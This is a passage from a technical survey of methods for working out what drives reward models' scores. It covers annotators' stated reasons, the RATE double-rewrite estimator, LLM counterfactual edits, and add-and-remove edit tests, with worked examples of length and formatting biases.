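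HelpSteer2's ratings would allow a similar test for a whole dataset. A regression could estimate how much the difference in verbosity ratings affects choices, controlling for correctness and coherence. The LLM found that 23.6% of justifications discussed verbosity and 61.4% discussed correctness. If verbosity affected choices as much as correctness did, annotators would seem to be underreporting it. The comparison would be rough, because people don't mention every reason and may mention a minor one because it's easy to describe.

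### Improving the evidence from reasons

To test whether annotators' explanations reveal more than an outsider could guess, researchers could show the same responses to people who didn't make the choices, tell them which response won, and ask them to write a reason for preferring it. If both groups' explanations match the active criteria 60% of the time, the annotators' explanations add little to what outsiders could guess. The guesses may still be right, since outsiders can often see why one response is better. If the annotators' rate is clearly higher, they are probably reporting something that the responses and label alone don't reveal. An LLM could write the outside explanations cheaply. ICAI's first step already asks an LLM for very similar explanations, so a list of criteria from ICAI especially needs this comparison.

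Differences between annotators provide a more demanding test. Suppose researchers read the reasons people gave for half of their choices and find that 100 of 500 annotators mention formatting. If, in the other half, the better-formatted response wins 70% of the time for those 100 people and 55% for the rest, then what people say about formatting predicts what they choose. A shared belief that good answers have good formatting would not produce this difference. Community Alignment might suit this test, since its annotators differ over paragraphs and lists. Researchers should compare people on similar prompts, because those who mention formatting may ask more questions that call for a list.

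Wu recommends considering another option, in which annotators commit to explicit criteria before choosing a response. This prevents them from inventing criteria afterwards to fit their choice, but it may also change the choice. Someone who has just written "accuracy" may check facts they would otherwise have ignored. The stated criteria would then describe careful annotation better than they describe the quick judgements in most existing datasets. Researchers could measure this effect by randomly assigning some annotators to state their criteria first and others to choose as usual, then comparing the labels.

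### What matches and mismatches support

A criterion that predicts the labels is more likely to have influenced them if annotators also give it as a reason. This evidence is fairly weak if the match doesn't account for whether the property counts for or against a response, or if people who didn't label the data give the same reason just as often. It is considerably stronger if the annotators who mention the property are also the ones whose choices depend on it. Even then, it is evidence about the annotators, not about a reward model trained on their labels.

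A criterion that predicts the labels but never appears in the reasons could be a proxy, like length in a dataset whose annotators wanted complete answers. It could also be a real influence that people don't notice, like the position of the stockings, or one that the guidelines discourage them from mentioning. The reasons don't show which explanation is right, but changing the response and asking people to judge it again can help. Developers shouldn't discard the criterion in the meantime, because a reward model can learn it in any of these cases.

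Annotators may also give a reason that is missing from the list. Accuracy is a likely example. Movva and colleagues think that text embeddings are unlikely to capture whether a response is correct, so WIMHF would probably miss a preference for accuracy, which HelpSteer's annotators mention constantly. In that case, the mismatch comes from a limitation of the method. If the property is on the list but doesn't predict the labels, annotators may disagree about it, or the responses may seldom differ on it. Annotators may also be repeating criteria from their guidelines.

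Annotators' reasons can also help correct a criterion's wording. In Community Alignment, responses that emphasised sustainability usually lost, possibly because the subject was irrelevant to the prompts. If annotators wrote "I only asked about outfits", that would support replacing "dislikes sustainability" with a criterion about relevance. If they objected to environmental advice even when they had asked for it, the original wording would be more accurate.

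## Estimating a criterion's effect on a reward model by rewriting responses

The reasons annotators give for their preferences are evidence about people, so finding out what drives a reward model's scores requires counterfactual edits to the responses it scores. The main difficulty is changing only one property with each edit.

### The average treatment effect

Statisticians call a criterion's effect on the score, averaged over many responses, the average treatment effect (ATE), a term they also use for drug trials. In this case the "treatment" is the criterion:

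ATE = E[R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0))]

X is a prompt and R is the reward model's score. Y(1) is a response that meets the criterion, Y(0) is the same response changed only so that it doesn't, and E is the average over all the prompts and responses of interest. For example, if the criterion is "uses a numbered list", Y(1) and Y(0) have the same facts, tone and length, and differ only in the list. A dataset contains only one of the two versions, so researchers have to write the other.

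Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, also define two narrower averages. The average treatment effect on the treated (ATT) measures how much meeting the criterion raises the scores of responses that already meet it. The average treatment effect on the untreated (ATU) measures how much meeting the criterion would raise the scores of responses that don't.

The ATU and ATT can differ a lot. Suppose a reward model adds 1 point when a brief answer is made detailed, but takes away only 0.2 when a detailed answer is made brief. The ATU is 1.0 and the ATT is 0.2. If 30% of the answers are detailed, the ATE is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 1.0 = 0.76, which describes neither group well. A developer who wants to know whether a chatbot could raise its scores by adopting a new habit needs the ATU.

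A reward model's scores have no natural unit. If the model follows the Bradley-Terry formula, an effect of 0.76 points means that the version with the criterion would beat the version without it about 68% of the time. To compare models whose scores have different ranges, Reber and colleagues standardise each effect by the spread of the scores.

### Why comparing average scores is misleading

A simple estimate of a criterion's effect is the difference in average score between existing responses that meet it and those that don't. Reber and colleagues call this the naive method. Other differences between the two groups can distort the estimate, as they can with preference labels.

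Suppose a reward model's score doesn't depend on whether a film review is positive or negative, but is 2 points lower if the review contains typos. If 40% of the negative reviews and 10% of the positive ones contain typos, the negative reviews lose 0.8 points on average and the positive ones 0.2. The naive method then estimates the effect of positive sentiment as 0.6 points when the true effect is zero, and collecting more reviews would make the estimate more precise without removing this bias.

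Unlike a regression with controls, a rewrite keeps the original's typos, topic and length without anyone having to list them, provided the rewriter doesn't change them.

### Ideal edits and the edits LLMs make

In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) define the ideal counterfactual as the answer that would have existed if one attribute had been different and every outside influence on the writing had stayed the same. They consider such a text intractable to produce, so they ask an LLM to change the attribute and as little else as possible. They acknowledge that other attributes may change too, such as length when an answer becomes clearer.

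Srivastava and colleagues' ideal differs slightly from the one in the ATE formula because it allows an edit to have consequences. If a clearer answer would naturally have been longer, the ideal version is longer too. Reber and colleagues want the two versions to be identical apart from the criterion, so length has to stay fixed. The first approach measures the effect of clarity together with whatever it brings with it, while the second measures the effect of clarity alone. Researchers need to decide which effect they want before they write the instructions for the LLM.

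Under either definition, LLMs make unwanted changes. These off-target changes can be harmless to a reader but still affect the score. GPT-4o, which Reber and colleagues use for rewriting, corrects typos even when told to change nothing else. In an example from *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025), a language model made a passage more informal. Adverbs rose from 4.3% to 14.2% of the text and interjections from 0.1% to 7.4%, but the added filler phrases also lengthened the average sentence and changed the reading difficulty. If a reward model scored the two versions differently, the cause could be the informality or the longer sentences.

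### Rewriting twice

Reber and colleagues solve this by making a second imperfect rewrite. Their method, Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators (RATE), starts with responses that already have a yes-or-no label for the criterion. GPT-4o rewrites each response to switch the criterion, adding it where it is absent and removing it where it is present. It then rewrites the result to switch the criterion back. The reward model scores both rewrites, and RATE subtracts the score of the version without the criterion from the score of the version with it, without using the original's score.

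- If the original meets the criterion: effect = R(second rewrite) − R(first rewrite)
- If it doesn't: effect = R(first rewrite) − R(second rewrite)

The average over the first group estimates the ATT, and the average over the second estimates the ATU. Averaging the two, weighted by group size, gives the ATE.

Reber and colleagues illustrate this with film reviews and the criterion "starts with a vowel", which should not matter to a reward model. They put typos into 30% of the words, but only in reviews that start with a vowel. The table shows their scores for two reviews and the effect each method would give.

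| Original review | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Effect from one rewrite | Effect from two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with a vowel, has typos | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 | −2.0 | 0 |
| Starts with a consonant, no typos | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 | 0 | −0.1 |

The first review began "It wsa great to see smoe". GPT-4o changed this to "Great to see some", which removed the initial vowel but also corrected the typos. Comparing this rewrite with the original makes starting with a vowel appear to lower the score by 2 points. The second rewrite restored "It was" but not the typos. The two rewrites therefore differ only in the opening, and they received the same score.

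GPT-4o rewrote the second review by the same process but made a different kind of error. It changed "My girlfriend" to "An ex-girlfriend", which made the review start with a vowel but also changed its meaning. The second rewrite began "My ex-girlfriend". Both rewrites contain the mistake, so it can't explain a difference between them.

A single rewrite fails here because the typos appear in only one group. If every review had contained typos, correcting them would have produced an estimated effect of −2 in the vowel group and +2 in the consonant group. With groups of equal size, these would have averaged to zero, so the ATE would have been right by luck even though the ATT and ATU were both badly wrong.

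RATE is cheap. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost Reber and colleagues about $60, roughly a quarter of a cent per review. At that price, a researcher could test all 32 WIMHF features on 1,000 responses each for about $77, plus the cost of running the reward model. Getting the rewriting instructions right takes more effort. When a response was a question, GPT-4o often answered it instead of rewriting it, until Reber and colleagues told it not to.

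### The two assumptions

To show when two rewrites give the right answer, Reber and colleagues divide the properties of a response into three parts. W is the criterion. Z is everything that rewriting never changes, such as the topic or language. ξ (xi) is everything that rewriting might change by accident, such as typos or formatting.

Their first assumption is that the accidental changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. GPT-4o must be equally likely to correct typos whether it is adding the criterion or removing it. The second is that the accidental properties make a separate contribution to the score:

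R = f(X, W, Z) + g(X, ξ)

Under these assumptions, the rewrite with the criterion has an expected score of f(X, 1, Z) plus the average of g over the rewriter's accidental changes. The rewrite without it has an expected score of f(X, 0, Z) plus the same average. Subtracting the second score from the first leaves f(X, 1, Z) − f(X, 0, Z), the effect of the criterion. If the researcher compared the first rewrite with the original instead, the original's value of g would remain in the result.

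According to the theorem, RATE's estimates of the ATE, ATT and ATU are correct on average under these assumptions, and their typical error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so quadrupling the number of responses halves it. The theorem also requires scores that stay within fixed limits, an independent random sample, and some responses of each kind. Reber and colleagues present it as proof that the method can work in at least some cases, and don't claim that real rewriters and reward models meet its conditions.

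Informality could break the first assumption. Suppose a reward model's score doesn't depend on informality but drops by half a point for filler. If the LLM adds filler whenever it makes a text informal and removes it whenever it makes a text formal, the informal version will always have more filler. Two rewrites would then give informality an effect of −0.5, just as one rewrite would, because a second rewrite cancels only the changes that both versions share.

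The first assumption also fails if accidental changes build up. The proof treats the accidental properties of both rewrites as draws from the same distribution, but a text the LLM has rewritten twice may have lost more detail than one it has rewritten once. If each rewrite lowers the score by 0.1 points, the ATT comes out 0.1 too low because the version with the criterion was rewritten twice, and the ATU comes out 0.1 too high because the version without it was. These errors cancel in the ATE if the groups are equal in size. Researchers can check for this problem by rewriting some responses a third and fourth time and seeing whether the scores keep drifting.

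The second assumption fails when the criterion's effect on the reward depends on something the rewriter changed. For instance, a reward model might add 0.5 points for more detail in plain text but 1.5 points in text with headings, because headings make a long answer easier to follow. If the original responses have no headings and GPT-4o always adds them, RATE will give 1.5 instead of 0.5. That is the correct effect for text formatted by GPT-4o, and it may be more useful if the developer's chatbot also uses headings, but it isn't the effect on the original responses.

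Rewriting can also fail because the criterion doesn't suit the response. Reber and colleagues give the example of a neutral question in HH-RLHF about whether someone wanted to fold clothes to the same size or perfectly square. The question had to be labeled positive or negative, and it was labeled negative. After two rewrites, it asked whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size" or "frustratingly square".

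In another of their examples, a matter-of-fact explanation of open burning also counted as negative. It scored 0.095, the positive rewrite scored 0.094, and the second rewrite, which added the word "Unfortunately", scored 0.082. The estimated effect of positive sentiment is therefore about −0.001 with one rewrite and +0.012 with two. The second figure is a fair comparison of positive and negative text, but it is little help in understanding the neutral original. Reber and colleagues recommend reading samples of the rewrites and leaving out datasets where the criterion often doesn't apply.

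### Tests with known answers

Nobody knows the true effect of length or tone on a real reward model, so Reber and colleagues built tests in which they could be fairly sure of the answer. In the first, they varied the number of typos added in the vowel example above. The estimated effect of starting with a vowel became more negative as they added typos when they used the naive method or a single rewrite, but stayed close to zero when they used two rewrites.

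The second test replaced the reward model with a classifier that scores how positive a text is, so length should have little effect on the scores. The samples of about 9,000 film reviews ranged from one in which length and sentiment were unrelated to one in which every positive review was long and every negative one was short. The naive method's estimate of length's effect depended heavily on the sample. Both rewriting methods gave estimates near zero, but the single-rewrite estimate became more negative as the relationship between length and sentiment strengthened, while RATE's stayed about the same.

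The right answer in both tests was zero, so a method that always gave zero would have passed. The tests show that RATE can avoid false effects, but not that it measures real ones accurately. A third test partly addresses this. Reber and colleagues estimated the effect of helpfulness on a reward model called ArmoRM, using responses that people had rated for helpfulness and complexity. They expected a positive effect of unknown size that would stay the same when they selected samples in which helpful responses were also more complex. The naive estimate rose as this correlation strengthened, while both rewriting estimates stayed nearly constant, and RATE's varied less. But a stable estimate can still be too high or too low. To check its size, researchers would need a reward model with a known effect, such as one whose score they had raised by exactly 1 point whenever a response contained a list.

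### How much reward models favour length

Reber and colleagues then applied RATE to several leading reward models. The naive method gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. They suggest that "length bias" in reward models may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation. The company NCSOFT built one of the models to try to remove several biases, including a bias towards length, from another model in the study. Judging by RATE's estimates, the new model improved on the earlier one by less than the naive method indicated, and may have started to penalise complexity.

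Reber and colleagues publish eight random examples for length, which show how the estimates can shrink. The texts are answers from ELI5, a collection of explanations written for non-experts, and ArmoRM scored them. When each original is compared with its first rewrite, length has a positive effect in all eight cases, averaging 0.019. When the two rewrites are compared, the effect is positive in five cases and negative in three, averaging 0.002. Eight examples are too few to estimate the effect, but they suggest two explanations for the gap.

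GPT-4o tidied the short answers while lengthening them. A rough list of the advantages of "ssd's" scored 0.134. The longer rewrite, which used the correct abbreviation and a neater list, scored 0.174, but shortening it again only lowered the score to 0.163. Most of the apparent benefit of length here therefore came from changes that remained after the shortening.

The other concerns long answers, which may lose something in the first rewrite that the second can't restore. An answer about the website Digg scored 0.137 at its original length, 0.113 after GPT-4o shortened it, and 0.110 after GPT-4o lengthened it again, partly by adding a remark that changing platforms had been "quite a journey". An LLM told to make an answer longer and "change *nothing* else" can add little except padding. RATE's small effects may therefore mean that padding doesn't change reward models' scores much, even if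 the models reward the extra content that usually makes answers longer. This fits Reber and colleagues' interpretation, but it wouldn't reassure a developer whose chatbot had learned to pack every answer with marginally relevant facts.

Bharadwaj and colleagues used the same double rewrite on newer reward models and LLM judges. They rewrote a GPT-4o response to amplify a property, then rewrote that version to remove it. The models preferred the more verbose version 60.1% of the time and the version formatted as a list 89.5% of the time. They tested each property on only 100 prompts, so for a single model the length figure would have a margin of error of almost 10 points. List formatting clearly affects these models, but the evidence on length is much weaker.

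These percentages count how often the amplified version won, so they aren't average treatment effects. If the verbose version scores 0.2 points higher in 60 of 100 pairs and 0.5 points lower in the other 40, it wins 60% of the time but scores 0.08 points lower on average. Researchers should report both the win rate and the average change in score. Bharadwaj and colleagues also started only from ordinary responses and added the property, so their results resemble the ATU and don't show what would happen if an already wordy response became shorter.

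Later work suggests that some developers have overcorrected for length. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school maths questions, where a longer answer can still be correct. Each question had an incorrect answer (184 words on average), a correct one (171 words) and a more verbose version of the correct one (477 words). A model unaffected by length would score the correct answer above the incorrect one equally often with either version, but all five models showed a significant difference. An older model did better when the correct answer was verbose. Several newer ones did worse, and sometimes scored the concise incorrect answer above the verbose correct one. Fein and colleagues link this to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for length.

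The comparison used only one rewrite. The concise and verbose answers both came from the same small LLM, so a difference between human and LLM writing can't explain the result. But the verbose answers went through the LLM one more time, which may have made a few of them harder to follow. Rewriting the verbose answers to make them concise again would show how much the extra pass mattered.

A criterion such as "prefers longer responses" can therefore be true of one reward model and false of another. Before testing it, researchers should also decide what kind of length they mean. They could have the LLM write three longer versions of each response, one that repeats points, one that adds examples and one that explains each step more fully, and estimate a separate effect for each kind of change. If only the last two raised the score, "more thorough" would describe the model's preference better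 than "longer".

### Later criticism of LLM edits

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compared to What?* that every edit changes the wording as well as the intended property, and that language models react to wording. When they tested DeepSeek-R1 on 919 medical exam questions, swapping the patient's gender changed its answer 14.9% of the time. Paraphrasing a single sentence changed it 14.1% of the time, so the 14.9% figure alone doesn't show gender bias. They then repeated an earlier study of how language models respond to gender and writing style in medical questions. Only 5 of 120 tests found an effect larger than that of paraphrasing.

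The paraphrase has to change about as much text as the edit does. In the repeated study, paraphrases that altered 5% of the text changed a model's answer to one question 6% of the time, and those that altered 60% changed it 14% of the time. Comparing a heavy edit with a light paraphrase would therefore make the edit look important whatever it changed. Paraphrasing can also alter the meaning slightly, which makes the test stricter, so an edit that has no more effect than a paraphrase may still have a small effect.

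This criticism applies less to the ATE than to counts of changed answers. If rewording raises some scores and lowers others at random, the changes cancel in an average but all add to the count. Averaging doesn't completely remove the problem, though. When Yang and colleagues repeated a study of demographic bias in high-stakes decisions, some average effects were large, but none of the 14 demographic comparisons was distinguishable from the effect of a paraphrase of the same size. Researchers using RATE can add a similar control by running both rewrites on a criterion that shouldn't matter, such as starting with a vowel. If its estimated effect is as large as that of the criterion they care about, they have no evidence that the criterion matters.

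Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, tested how well LLM edits estimate effects when the correct effect is known. They had GPT-4o write texts such as job applicants' personal statements from a list of facts, a persona and a template. To create a counterfactual, they changed one fact, updated any others that depended on it, and had GPT-4o write the text again with the same persona and template. They took the difference between a model's predictions for the two texts as the correct effect. They then asked an LLM to edit the original text directly, and compared the effect of that edit with the correct one.

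The edits did poorly, with an average error of 0.55 (0 is perfect) across five models and three datasets. When Toker and colleagues compared the effects of two changes, estimates from the edits ranked them correctly 49% of the time, about as often as guessing. Matching, which looks for a similar existing text with a different value of the property, had an error of 0.34 and ranked the effects correctly 74% of the time. It judged similarity using a model trained on the same prediction task.

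By contrast, an earlier study of restaurant reviews found that LLM edits beat matching. Toker and colleagues suggest that the LLM edits scored well because people had written that study's reference counterfactuals by editing the reviews, and LLMs are good at imitating human edits. Neither result directly tests RATE, since the LIBERTy comparison used single edits and didn't involve reward models. But the LIBERTy comparison does show that an edit can look right to a reader and still give a wrong estimate of the effect. Matching would also be worth trying on preference data, which often contain several responses to the same prompt.

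Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) try to improve the edits themselves in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*. They use sparse autoencoders, like the one in WIMHF, to find features inside a language model, then adjust those features to generate text. They still find substantial bias in simple comparisons of the resulting texts, because each text carries information about its other properties as well as the intended change. They correct for those other properties statistically.

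*RewardExplainer* (2026) adds and removes one criterion at a time, after first checking whether the criterion applies to the response and finding the passage to edit. This could prevent rewrites like the "annoyingly" folded clothes. In its evaluation, two LLMs rate each rewrite from 1 to 10 for how well it makes the intended change and preserves the rest. These ratings can catch careless edits, but changes that the LLMs overlook may still affect the reward model's score. Comparing the scores of the originals with those of the second rewrites is a useful further check. When Reber and colleagues did this for sentiment in HH-RLHF, the scores had clearly shifted, even though the second rewrite was supposed to undo the first.

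## Testing each criterion by adding it and removing it

An average treatment effect measures how much a criterion changes a reward model's scores across many responses, but it doesn't explain why the model scored one particular response above another. Researchers can test whether the criterion contributed to that gap by editing both responses. If it did, adding the criterion to the lower-scored response should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scored response should lower its score.

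Requiring both results protects against some side effects of rewriting. Suppose the LLM making the edits also corrects typos, and the reward model favours clean text. The corrections raise the score after either edit, so a criterion with no effect of its own will seem to work when the LLM adds it but not when the LLM removes it. If the LLM tends to make texts worse, the opposite happens. A side effect that always moves scores in the same direction can therefore make such a criterion pass one test, but not both. Side effects that differ between the two edits can still make it pass both.

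### Anchoring each edit

In *RewardExplainer*, a small LLM called the explainer is given a prompt, two responses, and which response scored higher, and it proposes criteria that might explain why. Each criterion must describe one behaviour that a small edit could add or remove.

Before any editing, another LLM marks the criterion as present, absent or unclear in each response. It also copies up to five phrases, each at most five words long, that show the criterion. The test continues only if the criterion is clearly present in the higher-scored response and absent or much weaker in the lower-scored one. The LLM then edits around the copied phrases. It is instructed not to correct mistakes or add facts, and to return nothing if a small edit can't add or remove the criterion.

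The anchoring phrases and the check before editing mostly help with removal. On 50 pairs, GPT-5-mini rated the quality of removals 9.3 out of 10 on average with these steps and 8.0 without them. Additions scored 9.6 with the steps and 9.4 without. A criterion often appears in several places, so an LLM without a list of those places may delete only the most obvious instance.

Even edits with high ratings can change more than one thing. In a published example, someone asks why cattle can fly, and the criterion is that the response answers directly before giving context. Adding an opening sentence that says cattle can't fly raised the lower-scored response's score from 0.30 to 3.03. But that response also contained a muddled remark about cattle having wings, so the new sentence made it more accurate as well as more direct. The removal was cleaner because the LLM only moved the answer to the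 end of the higher-scored response and slightly reworded the explanation. That lowered the score from 7.06 to 5.75. The criterion passed both tests, but directness alone may not explain why the lower-scored response's score rose.

### Prediction is a poor substitute for editing

The evaluation used 300 pairs that the explainer had not seen in training, with three criteria for each pair. It compared the explainer with GPT-4o and with Contrastive Explanations, a method from *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024). For Contrastive Explanations, GPT-4o chose three criteria per pair from the method's fixed list of 15, which includes clarity, correctness and verbosity.

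An LLM judge also read each criterion with the two responses in random order and picked the response that fitted it better. The criterion counted as a correct prediction if the reward model had scored that response higher. The table shows the results for the reward model FsfairX. The explainer was Qwen3-4B, which has about 4 billion parameters.

| Source of criteria | Correct prediction | Passes when added | Passes when removed | Passes both |
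|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive Explanations | 74.5% | 27.4% | 28.3% | 21.1% |
| GPT-4o | 74.6% | 45.6% | 43.5% | 35.6% |
| Explainer before training on edit results | 73.6% | 45.0% | 42.5% | 32.3% |
| Explainer after training on edit results | 91.6% | 65.3% | 58.6% | 48.4% |

Contrastive Explanations and GPT-4o predict the reward model's preference almost equally well, but GPT-4o's criteria pass both edits far more often. On a Skywork reward model, the explainer not yet trained on edit results predicted preferences less well than Contrastive Explanations (60.8% against 72.1%), but its criteria passed both edits more often (27.1% against 23.1%).

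A high prediction score doesn't guarantee a high pass rate either. After training, the explainer's criteria predicted FsfairX's preference 91.6% of the time, but at least 47% of those correct predictions came from criteria that didn't pass both edits. The share is 47% if every criterion that passed both also predicted correctly, and higher otherwise.

This kind of prediction is easier than predicting held-out comparisons, because the explainer already knows which response won. If only the preferred response mentioned Tuesday, "mentions Tuesday" would count as a correct prediction. The results therefore don't measure how often a criterion with good held-out accuracy fails an edit test. But such a criterion can also fail, as it does when length stands in for completeness.

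The pass rates also seem to count criteria that never reached the editing stage as failures. The trained explainer's pass rates match whole numbers out of all 900 criteria (436 passed both edits, for example), even though the check before editing presumably rejected some. Counting rejected criteria as failures would partly explain the poor results for Contrastive Explanations, because it is unclear whether more of an attribute such as "complexity" is better, and the attribute may not clearly distinguish the two responses.

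Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, found a similar gap in text classifiers between the patterns that predict a label and the patterns a model uses. They had an LLM propose surface patterns, each with a line of code that checks whether a text contains it, and kept those associated with a label in two separate parts of the data. One of their datasets, MNLI, consists of sentence pairs labeled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appears. If a third of the pairs without "never" are contradictions, about 59% of the pairs with it are.

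GPT-4o then removed each pattern from a sample of texts while trying to keep the correct label the same. The code confirmed that the pattern was gone, and a second LLM checked the meaning. Removing the pattern lowered the predicted probability of the associated label for nine of ten patterns in BERT but only six in RoBERTa, although both models had learned from the same data. A correlation in the training data may therefore influence one model and not another. In sentiment classification, none of the patterns passed.

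Ravuru and Srivastava tested removal but not addition, so an edit that lowered the probability for some other reason could have counted as a pass. They also looked for patterns in RewardBench2, a set of preference data for evaluating reward models, but did not run the edit test there, so those patterns are still only correlations. Their use of code to check edits is worth copying for criteria such as "uses a numbered list", because it removes any doubt about whether the edit worked. Such a check would be much harder to write for "more empathetic".

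### What pass rate would irrelevant edits give?

A pass rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often an irrelevant criterion would pass. If irrelevant edits raised and lowered scores equally often, and the two test results were independent, such a criterion would pass each test 50% of the time and both 25% of the time. If edits instead lowered the score 80% of the time, whether they added or removed the criterion, it would pass the addition test 20% of the time and the removal test 80% of the time, so it would pass both 16% of the time (0.2 × 0.8).

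The share of irrelevant criteria that pass both parts of the test could also be higher than 25%, because the test selects responses by their scores. A low-scoring response may have faults that almost any rewrite would fix, while a high-scoring one has more room to get worse. If irrelevant edits raised the lower score 60% of the time and reduced the higher score 70% of the time, 42% of irrelevant criteria would pass both parts.

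The estimated share of criteria that affect the score depends heavily on the baseline. If every criterion that affects the score passes both edits, the trained explainer's 48.4% would mean that about 31% of its criteria affect the score with a baseline of 25%, but only 11% with a baseline of 42%. *RewardExplainer* includes random edits in its comparison of rewriting quality but gives no pass rate for them. To measure the baseline, researchers should put irrelevant criteria through every step, including the check before editing, because that check would reject some of them and lower their pass rate.

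Jiang and colleagues did test random edits, though with a stricter standard for success. An edit had to make the preferred response score below the rejected one, or the rejected response score above the preferred one. GPT-4o wrote 15 versions of each response, either by changing one attribute at a time or by making random changes. The table shows how often at least one of the 15 versions reversed the reward model's preference.

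| Dataset | Preferred response falls below: random edits | Preferred response falls below: attribute edits | Rejected response rises above: random edits | Rejected response rises above: attribute edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, harmless | 64% | 76% | 38% | 85% |
| HH-RLHF, helpful | 84% | 81% | 23% | 98% |
| HelpSteer2 | 86% | 83% | 5% | 39% |

On two of the three datasets, random edits made the preferred response lose at least as often as attribute edits did. Almost any careless change can spoil a good answer, so a fall in score after a removal is weak evidence unless it is larger than the fall from an irrelevant edit. Random edits seldom made the rejected response win, so a rise in score after an addition is stronger evidence. However, Jiang and colleagues also told GPT-4o to make the response better or worse overall, so some of the attribute edits may have worked because they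 improved the answer in other ways.

### Training and scoring on the same test

The explainer's high pass rate calls for some caution, because the explainer was trained to pass the same kind of test. It first learned to imitate criteria that GPT-4o wrote for 4,825 pairs. Then it proposed new criteria for 4,000 pairs, and an LLM tested each one with both edits. Further training made the explainer more likely to produce criteria that passed and less likely to produce an equal number of those that failed. On FsfairX, this second stage raised the pass rate from 32.3% to 48.4%.

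The explainer may have learned what the reward model favours, or it may have learned which criteria tend to pass. For example, "adds supporting details" lets the editing LLM change a lot of text, and some of those changes may raise the score for other reasons. The jump in prediction from 73.6% to 91.6% is similarly ambiguous. A criterion must clearly separate the two responses to pass the check before editing, so the explainer had a strong incentive to propose obvious differences.

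The evaluation reduces this problem by using new pairs and by having GPT-5-mini make the edits instead of GPT-5.4-mini, which made them during training. But both LLMs come from OpenAI and may make similar edits. Three training runs with different random seeds gave similar pass rates on another reward model (42.9% to 44.5%), so a lucky run can't explain the result, but all three used the same test. A test that played no part in training, such as edits by people or the double rewriting used in RATE, would give better evidence.

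### A change in score or a reversed preference

In the two-way test, an edit passes if the score moves in the right direction by any amount. A reversed preference is a stronger result. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a response that leads by 0.4 points has a 60% predicted chance of winning. If removing a criterion lowers its score by 0.6, it trails by 0.2 and its chance falls to 45%, which reverses the preference. With a 3-point lead, the same drop would lower its chance only from 95% to 92%.

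Both outcomes appear in one of *RewardExplainer*'s examples, in which two responses try to solve 2v − 24 + 26 = 0 and neither gets the correct answer, −1. One response works through the problem in steps and scores 4.81, while the other just states an answer and scores 2.39. Adding steps to the second raised its score to 3.70, which was still lower than the first's. Removing the steps from the first lowered its score to 1.23, which reversed the preference. Restating the equation before solving it also passed both tests, so a table of passes would show the two criteria as equally well supported, but these edits changed the scores by only 0.72 and 0.47 points and did not reverse the preference.

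Jiang and colleagues call an edit a counterfactual if it reverses the preference and a semifactual if it doesn't. They measure a reward model's sensitivity to an attribute by how often edits to that attribute reverse the preference. This measure is easy to understand, but it depends on how close the original scores were. An edit that changes a score by 0.6 points will reverse many preferences in a dataset of near-ties and very few in a dataset of clear wins. This may partly explain why attribute edits rarely made a rejected response the preferred one in HelpSteer2, where Jiang and colleagues had kept only pairs in which one response was better on every rating.

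Researchers should report both results, because they matter for different uses. A developer who uses the reward model to pick the best of several responses needs to know about reversals. Reinforcement learning uses the scores themselves, so a criterion can influence a chatbot even if it never reverses a preference.

### Why a real criterion can fail one edit

A criterion can affect the score even if one of the two edits doesn't change it. Suppose a reward model adds 1 point for clear structure, which can come from either headings or a numbered list. Adding a list to a plain response raises its score, but removing the list from a response that also has headings doesn't change the score. Researchers would have to remove the headings too to see the score drop.

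Scores can also level off once a response is good enough. In another example from *RewardExplainer*, someone asks whether a MacBook has three or four legs, and the lower-scored response says four. Adding a description of the laptop's physical structure raised that response's score by 5.73 points. The higher-scored response said that a MacBook has no legs, and removing the description from it lowered its score by only 0.69. It may have been so much better than the other response that losing one detail hardly mattered. The addition may also have corrected the claim about legs, in which case much of the increase came from accuracy. Both edits passed the test here, but random changes in wording could easily hide a smaller drop in score.

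Jiang and colleagues found little relationship between the effects of removing an attribute and adding it. They ranked the 15 attributes by how often making the preferred response worse reversed the preference, then by how often making the rejected response better did. Across three reward models and three datasets, the correlation between the rankings (Kendall's tau) ranged from 0.03 to 0.49. Without ties, these values mean that the rankings put two randomly chosen attributes in the same order about 52% and 75% of the time, respectively. Some of the disagreement is probably noise, but researchers can't assume that an attribute that reverses the preference when removed from the preferred response will also reverse it when added to the rejected one.

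The effect may also depend on the prompt. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) tested seven kinds of formatting on the reward model Skywork-V2-8B. On 512 varied prompts, the model favoured only bold text. On 64 requests for how-to guides, it also strongly favoured lists.

If raters prefer lists only on how-to questions, the tests of adding and removing a list on the same prompt should usually both pass on those questions and both fail elsewhere. But if researchers remove lists from responses that have them and add lists to responses to other prompts, removing lists can seem to matter more than adding them. Lists are probably most common in how-to answers, so most removals would be on prompts where lists matter and most additions on prompts where they don't. Reporting additions and removals separately for each kind of prompt would reveal the problem.

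### From one pair to a general criterion

If a criterion passes both edits on one pair, that is evidence only for that pair. Jiang and colleagues noticed that adding the words "the hell" to a response about dog fights raised its score from a reward model built by NCSOFT. When they made the same change in 110 similar comparisons, the model scored the rude version higher only 30% of the time, so the first example was a poor guide to its scoring. An older, smaller model scored the rude version higher 75% of the time.

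*RewardExplainer* combines criteria from 100 pairs into 15 general ones for a reward model called RM-Mistral-7B. One criterion is that the model scores direct answers with little extra commentary higher, while another is that it scores answers higher when they add background and broader implications. Both could be right on different prompts, but neither description specifies when it applies. The published pass rates are for criteria on individual pairs, so the general versions need their own edit test on new pairs. Researchers should choose those pairs without first checking whether the criterion seems to explain the scores.

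### Using edits to search for criteria

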